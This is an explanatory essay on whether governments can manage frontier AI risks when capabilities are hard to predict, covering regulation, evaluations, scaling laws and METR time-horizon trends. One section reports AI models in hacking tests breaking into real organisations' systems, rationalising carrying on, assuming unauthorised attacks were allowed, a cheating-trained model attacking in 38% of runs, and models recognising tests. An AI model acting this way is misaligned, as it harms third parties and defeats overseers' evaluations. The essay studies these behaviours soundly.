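# Whether governments are equipped to mitigate AI risks, and why unknown capabilities make regulation hard to time

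## The argument and where it comes from

Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, helped organise an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. The next month he told The New York Times that nobody knows what the most advanced AI systems will be able to do, not even the people who build them. He said the subject was urgent because there was a real question about whether governments are equipped to deal with the risks and mitigate them. The newspaper published his remarks on 6 December under the headline "How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.'s Harms".

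Clifford was talking about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was at the frontier in 2023 but is far behind it now. A few private companies build these models, which is unusual for a technology that matters for national security. Clifford argued in an article for The House, *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, that private firms had dominated AI more than any other strategically important technology of the last 200 years. He later told TIME that governments have protocols for talking to one another, but until recently had none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

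The summit was held at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed with the European Union on a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. Clifford was the prime minister's representative for the summit. Earlier that year he had helped to design the government taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), which tests frontier models. He therefore had a stake in the argument, which supported the need for a body he had helped to create. His day job gave him an opposing interest, because he ran Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people to found technology start-ups, and start-up investors seldom ask for more regulation.

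### The steps of the argument

Clifford had given members of parliament a longer version of the argument on 8 November, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment brings more capability, he said, where a capability is something a model can do when someone tries to get it to. But he said neither governments nor developers could tell what a model would be capable of, "particularly in specific domains", before it existed. By default, the companies would make the new models available to a very broad range of people.

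This claim is narrower than the remark in the newspaper. On this view, people can foresee the general direction but not particular abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers or designing a pathogen, which are the ones that worry governments.

With the steps that Clifford left unspoken filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can say in advance what the next AI systems will be able to do.
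2. Some new capabilities could do grave harm soon after they appear.
3. Governments take much longer to respond than capabilities take to arrive.
4. Governments lack other adequate means of mitigating the harm.
5. So governments must prepare, or act, before they know what the systems can do.

Steps (1) to (3) are factual. Anyone can check (1) against the record of past forecasts, and (3) compares two measurable lengths of time. The claim about harm in (2), though, was almost entirely a forecast in 2023. Clifford told the committee that the risk from models at the time was relatively low, and he called it an open question whether anyone could use a model to carry out a large cyberattack or to plan a biological attack from end to end.

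Step (4) is partly a factual claim about the engineers, legal powers and emergency services governments have, and partly a judgment about whether these are adequate, which depends on how much harm people are willing to risk. Clifford's case for it was mostly about skills. He wrote in The House that governments had "lacked the skills and infrastructure" to understand AI systems. He went further after the summit in *Matt Clifford*, a ChinaTalk interview, saying that even a government that wanted only to regulate AI would need "more state capacity than most countries have today". State capacity is a government's practical ability to learn, decide, act and enforce, as distinct from its formal powers.

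The conclusion, (5), is a judgment that depends on (1) to (4) and on the assumption that waiting would do more harm than acting on a wrong guess. A person can accept all four steps and still reject (5), because rules that lawmakers write in ignorance also do damage. Scholars of technology call this choice between waiting and acting in ignorance the Collingridge dilemma. The leaders of the two parties in the US House of Representatives split roughly along these lines in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, called AI serious and wanted companies to develop it safely, but he left it to them whether to slow down, arguing that a moratorium would lose the country its edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately".

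The phrase "prepare, or act" also covers a wide range of measures, from preparing by hiring people who can test models to acting by forbidding a company to release one. In 2023 the British government prepared but held back from legislating. When a member of the committee asked why the government had not proposed an AI bill, Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, replied that ministers had "not yet seen evidence" that the existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. Mian treated the safety of frontier models separately, as a gap that the new institute would help to fill. The government therefore held both that nobody could know what was coming and that it should wait for evidence before legislating. Those positions are compatible only if testing produces the evidence early enough for a law to follow, which (3) puts in doubt.

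People were still asking Clifford's question in September 2026. The New York Times returned to it that month in "As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind", which drew on more than 20 interviews, according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026). Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters that no government was ready (*Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates*, The Straits Times, 2026). But his reasons were jobs, attacks and addiction to AI companions, none of which depends on (1).

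### How developers make and release a frontier model

A developer first trains a model by running a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model becomes good at predicting text or other data. This takes an enormous amount of calculation, or compute. By Clifford's figure in The House, GPT-4 took 100 million times as much as a model that had beaten people at a set of image-recognition tasks a decade earlier. The developer then fine-tunes the resulting base model, training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data so that it follows instructions or does well in a particular field. Because no engineer writes the model's abilities in by hand, the developer has to find out afterwards what they are.

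The next step is testing, which took OpenAI six months for GPT-4 and was done largely in-house, with a few external contractors. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To learn whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers give it hacking tasks and try to get its best performance by rewording the request, giving it software tools or training it further. This is called elicitation. Other evaluations look at how a model behaves without elicitation. British testers presented one at Bletchley in which they changed the cues about a user's social class, and the model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. Mian told the committee that much of that early work had not been peer reviewed.

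How a company releases a model determines how much control it keeps. It can offer the model through a chatbot, keeping the weights on its own machines and the ability to switch the chatbot off. It can also let customers fine-tune the model. Or it can publish the model in full, so that anyone can run and alter it, but then it cannot take back the copies people have made. Clifford's rule was that governments should get at least the same form of access as the public: chat access to a chatbot, fine-tuning access if customers can fine-tune the model, and the full model if it is published.

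The model keeps changing after that, so a test result describes it only at one moment and in one form. Clifford told a member that ChatGPT did not learn from one conversation to the next, but developers issue upgrades, customers fine-tune models, and users discover better ways to prompt them. Two days before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was making fine-tuning easier.

This matters for (1) because people know least about a model before training, the stage Clifford described to the committee, and more once testers have access to the finished model. A government with access at that point could learn a lot before the public does, if the testing lasts long enough. Clifford doubted that it would. He said OpenAI had been able to take six months because it had no serious rival with a chat product, but for the next model "the commercial pressure to release it early will be very large". Companies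 also lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats needed to test for the worst cases. He gave both as reasons for putting testers inside government. However, neither company nor government testers can help much if a model does damage earlier, while the developer is still running it internally.

### Statutes, rules, orders and promises

A government that wants developers to behave differently has several instruments to choose from, and the quick ones tend to be weak.

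A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone it covers, courts enforce it, and it usually stays in force until the legislature changes it. New York's legislature, for example, passed a bill requiring companies to report AI safety incidents, according to Quartz. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and lawmakers adopted in 2024, has similar force across the member states.

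Regulators write agency rules under powers that an earlier statute gave them. This avoids waiting for a new law, but the rules cannot go beyond those powers. In 2023, Britain relied on its existing regulators. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, had already issued guidance, rather than a new rule, on how that law applied to training and using AI models, and had taken enforcement action. Tracey Crouch, a member of the committee, asked Mian whether the other regulators could do the same without exceeding their legal authority. He said the government would keep the matter under review.

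An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the officials below them, and it needs no vote. President Biden signed one on AI in the week of the summit, and a draft memorandum that followed would have required every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. Orders reach private companies less directly, through powers that agencies already hold or through the government's own purchasing. Governor Gavin Newsom of California used purchasing. According to Quartz, his order requires AI companies that contract with the state to follow safety and privacy standards. The weakness of executive orders is that a successor can cancel them as easily as they were signed, as President Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

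Voluntary commitments are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. Lawyers group them with standards and codes of practice as "soft law". On the second day at Bletchley, nine developers agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as the other parties to the agreement. Clifford told the committee that, legally, the parties could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". But the agreement came together much faster than the AI Act, which took more than three years. Clifford told ChinaTalk that he had worked on the summit for ten weeks.

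### Regulating and mitigating

All four instruments can be ways of regulating, which means making rules for developers. Clifford's remark to the newspaper was about mitigating, which is broader and includes any available way of reducing harm. A government can mitigate without any developer's cooperation, for example by repairing a flaw in its software before an attacker finds it or by preparing hospitals for an epidemic.

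A government may be equipped to control how AI is developed but not to prepare for its effects, or the reverse. Clifford spoke to the committee of AI "makers" and AI "takers", and at that time every company able to train a model at the largest scale was in the United States, London or China. A country with no such company has little control over how models are trained, whatever laws it passes, but it can still prepare. Rosman (2026) argues in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* that South Africa should stress-test its economic policies, build its own capacity to evaluate AI and get its institutions ready for rapid automation. A country could equally have full legal power over the leading developers but run its hospitals on old computers that any competent attacker could break into.

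In 2023, British officials used "mitigating" in a weaker sense, to describe groundwork that would not itself have repaired a computer or treated a patient. Asked in a government interview, *What does the future of AI look like?*, how Britain was mitigating the risks, Clifford cited an urgent conversation among countries, companies and academics. He also listed five objectives for the summit, including a shared understanding of the risks and better safety practice at the companies.

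The distinction matters most for (4). A hospital that is ready for an epidemic can respond whether the pathogen came from nature or from someone with an AI model's help, so a government that invests in hospitals has less need to foresee what the next model can do. But people can only prepare for kinds of harm they can name. If (1) means that nobody knows how good the next model will be at cyberattacks, a government can still strengthen its computers, but if it means that nobody can even list the abilities that might appear, it is much harder to know what to prepare for.

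## What it means for a capability to be unknown

An AI capability may be called unknown when the model does not exist yet, when the model is finished but nobody has tested it properly, or when testers have measured the capability but its consequences are unclear. These cases differ in who could find out and how soon, which affects what a government could usefully ask of a developer.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls step (1) of the argument the "unexpected capabilities problem". It claims that dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or detecting them, both during development and after release. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

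They also describe two other problems. The deployment safety problem is that a developer who knows exactly what a model can do may still fail to stop people from misusing it. Users find wordings that get around a model's refusals, and a model that can write advertising can also write propaganda. The proliferation problem is that models spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

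The unexpected capabilities problem is a lack of knowledge, while the other two are a lack of control. The three problems make each other worse, because a developer cannot design safeguards against an ability it has not noticed, and may publish a model before anyone finds a reason to withhold it. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments could not rely on regulating AI use in a few sensitive industries, because the person who exploits an unexpected ability may work outside them.

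### Abilities nobody foresaw before training

Developers can predict a model's average error fairly well from its size, data and compute, but particular abilities have sometimes appeared abruptly as models grew. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these jumps. But the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, describes many abilities that developers did not anticipate before training, whether or not they appeared suddenly.

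The developer can start to discover such abilities only during training, by testing partly trained versions. A regulator could therefore ask for notice of a large training run, a written risk assessment before it begins, and tests each time the compute used grows by a set amount. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave one developer zero for the last of these because its policy did not tie the frequency of testing to growth in compute.

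Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that developers avoid large jumps from one model to the next, which would limit how many new capabilities could appear at once.

### Abilities nobody has found yet

In September 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). Different specialists normally do those two jobs. Church says the keeper of a well-known list of unsolved ciphers has checked the solution and marked the entry as solved, according to DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026, in Chinese).

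Church used the model as it was, so the ability was there before he tried it. OpenAI may well have known that GPT-6 Astra was good at codes in general, so the example shows only that an outsider can be the first to find a specific ability in a finished model.

The developer and its testers get the first chance to make such discoveries, and after release anyone with access can. Testers cannot try everything, because the list of possible tasks is practically endless. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying, "You have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what a model can do. They also mention a user who found, years after GPT-3 came out, that an odd string of letters made it malfunction.

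A regulator could ask a developer to let outside experts test the model before release, with enough time and access for serious elicitation. It could also require a new risk assessment whenever users find something important. Releasing a model to a small group first would help, although a small group won't find as much as a million people would.

### Abilities people add after release

People can make a finished model more capable without training a new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted the methods into five types:

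- giving the model tools, such as a web browser
- writing better prompts
- running the model inside a program that organises its work, known as a scaffold
- generating several answers and choosing the best
- training it further on better data

To compare such different methods, they expressed each improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute. If a model trained with compute *C* and given an enhancement performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with a larger amount, *C′*, the "compute-equivalent gain" is *C′/C*. One model in their survey, Toolformer, had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. The extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

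Most of the surveyed methods had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Further training usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Telling a model to reason step by step required no training and had a gain above 9 on many tests, though it made answers about ten times as expensive to run.

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on one test does not make a model 20 times better in general. Learning to use a calculator, for example, mostly helps with arithmetic.

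Researchers have since measured the same effect in newer models. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that training models to reason at length before answering improved them about as much as using ten times the training compute. It called the estimate highly uncertain, and its figures for one family of models ranged from 1 to 100 times.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) tested the effect of using more compute while a model is running. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Raising the limit for each hacking task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) increased the best models' estimated time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14.

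Extra compute does not improve scores on every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised compute well beyond the usual limits on several public tests. Scores rose by an average of about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems and on a broad exam of expert knowledge. They barely changed on a medical test, or on a programming test whose usual limit was already high.

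Whether such gains create an ability or reveal an existing one affects who could have known about it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that further training elicits an ability if it makes the model more reliable at something it could already do, and creates one if it extends what the model can do. Extra running time leaves the weights unchanged, so it looks more like elicitation. A tester with the money for 50 million tokens could have found the longer time horizon before release, but could not have tried a tool or prompting method that nobody had invented yet.

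A regulator could address the first difficulty by asking for results at several levels of compute instead of a single score. For the second, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a level of ability below the one that testers consider dangerous. The right size for this buffer is a guess. The developer that scored zero on testing frequency got 25% for explaining how it allowed for later improvements because, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its explanation was too general and should have given the size of any buffer.

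People other than the developer can also make these improvements. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, and the cheapest further training they found cost less than 0.01% as much as a model's original training. For a model that cost as much as GPT-4, that would be under $5,000.

### Known abilities with unknown effects

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. It remained unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not do without it.

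In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and the rest to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, with some safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

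The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Participants also struggled to get accurate answers for some tasks, so a more skilled user might have gained more.

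The answer depended on what people did with the model, so more tests of the model alone would not have settled the question. A regulator could ask for trials like this one, for data on how customers use a model and for reports of harm. But trials are slow. This one ended in August 2025, and by the time its results came out in February 2026, the companies had released newer models.

### Whether a model can and whether it will

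This section concerns capability, which is different from propensity, or what a model tends to do in a given situation. A model that can break into a computer may never do so, and a test of its hacking skill will not show whether it would.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations' real systems during hacking tests. It had searched more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI reported a similar problem, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. These incidents are separate from one that AISI reported on 4 August, in which testers had deliberately given a model internet access,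 according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The tests were meant to measure hacking ability, and Anthropic had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally limit it. The main surprise was the models' propensity to carry on when there were strong signs that their targets were real.

In July Anthropic had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models seemed to have mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In its September assessment, it withdrew that explanation and blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Researchers had re-run Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, from various points in the record, with stronger hints that its surroundings were real. Its behaviour hardly changed until the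 evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also built a simulation with a deliberately easy break-in, so that the result would depend more on a model's willingness than on its skill. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version that researchers had trained to cheat at its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

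Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same behaviour before, so the propensity was not completely unknown, but the company's checks before release had not shown how severe it could be. The test set-up may also be to blame, since Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. The company was assessing its own models, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

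A regulator therefore needs to know more than how well a model can hack. It could also ask how the model behaves when a task is impossible or when it is unclear what the model is permitted to do, and require companies to isolate their tests and report incidents. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models and found that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

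### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Nobody knows" can also describe risk, uncertainty or ignorance. Under risk, in the narrow sense, people know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. An insurer with long records of house fires nearly has this knowledge. Under uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but have no sound way to estimate the odds. Under ignorance, there are possible outcomes that nobody has thought of.

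In his remark to the newspaper, Clifford clearly denied that this is a matter of risk. Taken literally, the remark describes ignorance. His narrower claim to the committee describes only uncertainty, because he could list the dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks. Anderljung and colleagues gave a similar list that also included personalised disinformation and evading human control.

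The dangers that worry governments most are easier to classify as uncertainty than as ignorance, because people had named them by 2023. Some ignorance remains, though. Hacking was a widely recognized risk before Anthropic's incidents, but the company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

Research can reduce uncertainty about a danger that people have already identified. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results of the laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. Forecasters can agree and still be wrong, so this convergence doesn't show that they know the odds.

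Governments cannot order a test for an ability that nobody has thought of, but they can require precautions that do not depend on knowing what it is. For example, Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, whether or not anyone has predicted what the model would do there.

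## How well developers and forecasters predict capabilities

Developers can forecast one property of a model very accurately before they train it. This is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. To forecast it, a developer trains a series of much smaller models, plots their losses against the compute they used and extends the curve. The formula for the curve is called a scaling law, and it usually has this form:

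loss = a·C^(−b) + c

Here *C* is the training compute, and the developer estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the small models. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because even a perfect model could not always predict a writer's next word. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the loss by the same percentage, which would be about 11% if *b* were 0.05.

Even if a developer knows what a model's loss will be, they do not know which tasks it will master. The loss is an average over many kinds of text, and only a tiny share of that text bears on any one skill. Two models could have the same loss even if one had learned long division and the other had memorised more football results. Practical tasks also tend to require many correct choices in a row, whereas the loss counts each token separately.

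### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how far this kind of forecasting had advanced by the year Clifford made his remark. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI made a very accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code, which had been kept out of the training data. It did this by fitting the scaling law to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, without looking at any partial results from the run.

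OpenAI also tried to predict an actual skill, using HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. This time the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close, and said its forecasts for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

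But OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method required estimating how often each small model solved each problem, so it used only problems that every model could solve at least once in many attempts. Developers can use this method to predict how much better a model will get at something that small models occasionally manage, but not to predict abilities that small models lack completely, which matter most for step (1) of the argument.

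OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time instead of by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4 also scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 report contains no advance forecast of that improvement. OpenAI said it would register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field.

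### Sudden jumps and how researchers score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), scores typically stay at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. The abilities it lists include multi-step reasoning and translating after seeing a few examples.

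Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps might be a "mirage" created by the choice of metric. Researchers often use all-or-nothing scores, which give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the argument with the curve *x^n*. If *x* rises steadily, *x^n* stays near zero for a long time before climbing steeply, so a graph of only a few models will appear to show a sudden jump.

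Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model has the same chance of success at each, and that one failure ruins the whole attempt. The chance of completing the task is the chance of success at one step multiplied by itself ten times:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If one model has an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task and the next has a 95% chance, a tester who records only completed tasks will see the success rate rise from 11% to 60%.

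A regulator may still care about the leap, because harm may depend on completing the whole task. For example, someone who completes only nine of the ten steps in making a virus does not have a virus. But testers can get early warning by measuring each step separately, which can show the model improving while it still almost never completes the task. To do this, they need to know what the steps are. The multiplication is also only a rough guide, because a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the table's figures.

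Some researchers think changing the metric does not remove every jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that some smooth metrics can improve for reasons unrelated to skill. They criticized the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the right answers, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the correct answers spread evenly among them, a model that always gives option A 100% gets an average score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, which is half the first model's score, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions.

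Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size, and concluded that emergent abilities appear when the loss falls to a certain tipping point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their finding that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". If they are right, a developer can use a scaling law to predict when a model will reach a known tipping point. But someone first has to locate that point by training a model that passes it.

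*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. Knowing that a model will assign more probability to the right answer is not enough to predict its score, because it may also assign more probability to a wrong one.

### How often task predictions work

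In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues improved along a smooth, predictable curve as the loss fell. Only 18 tasks (39%) showed this pattern. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or flat to show a useful trend.

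Small changes in the experiment also affected the trends. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that a second team had also studied, and the trend differed on three of them. On a test of common sense, one team's scores rose smoothly and the other's did not, although both had trained models on the same body of text. Their methods differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The disagreement on a test of yes-or-no questions is easier to explain, because the second team's models were too similar in loss to show a trend.

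The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and from models far below the frontier, so it is a poor estimate of how often OpenAI or Anthropic would succeed today. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may solve some of the problems they found. Still, their result shows that a developer needs to demonstrate that a task scales predictably before relying on a forecast of it.

Forecasting techniques have since improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula of earlier scaling laws with a neural network trained on the past scores of many openly published models. The network also uses errors on individual tokens, because averaging them loses useful information. Over 66 tasks, its predictions of a model's accuracy were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of scaling law. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its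 training data.

This is a large improvement, but the network requires data on how a model's accuracy has changed so far, so it is more useful for predicting the rest of a training run than for deciding whether to start one. The error on the one task that a regulator cares about could also be much larger than the 2% average.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the research, reports that carefully chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it. It also reports that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as developers keep the training data the same, even if they change the model's size or design. But developers do change their data, which makes forecasting harder. They also train models further after the initial run, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can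 end up with very different abilities as a result.

All these studies use existing tests. A government worried about biological weapons would first need a test that measures the right skill, and enough models scoring above zero to reveal a trend.

### The trend in time horizons

Forecasting becomes easier when researchers combine many tasks into a single measure, such as METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and hacking tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50% or 80%.

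METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, used 228 tasks. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 5 hours and 20 minutes. Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but the estimated rate depends heavily on which years one includes:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
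|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend has sped up, and a forecaster has to decide whether the latest pace will last. Over two years, the oldest trend implies about 13-fold growth and the newest about 300-fold. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, compared with 89 days on the newer set.

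ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, independently checked METR's calculations, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

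Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among METR's tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI models than the shorter ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a developer than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time does not mean that models are improving at a steady rate.

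In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast AI progress that year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that the long-run pace implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress was speeding up, and thought there was only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

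Time horizons were already difficult to measure. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Since May, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially and puts the pace of the original plot at one doubling every four months. The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

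Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, because the model gets a clear signal of success. Such training is harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. This gives forecasters some reason to expect faster progress in breaking into computers, where an attacker soon knows whether an attempt has worked, than in laboratory biology, but they cannot use it to predict when a particular breakthrough will happen.

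The writer Ramez Naam thinks the time-horizon trend is misleading even for research and software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons predicted from the models' general ability scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend would suggest.

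Naam inferred those expected horizons from another index, so they are not METR's own measurements, and critics have questioned the choice of index. But METR agrees that its tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, are tidier than most real work. The trend therefore gives regulators good evidence that models will soon do longer tasks of this kind, but weaker evidence about how useful the models will be to a criminal or a company.

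The pace could also change because AI now does some of the research that improves AI. METR spent three months studying this at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. If such gains compound, forecasts based on past trends will be too low. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year.

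Outsiders cannot check this finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Forecasters' record

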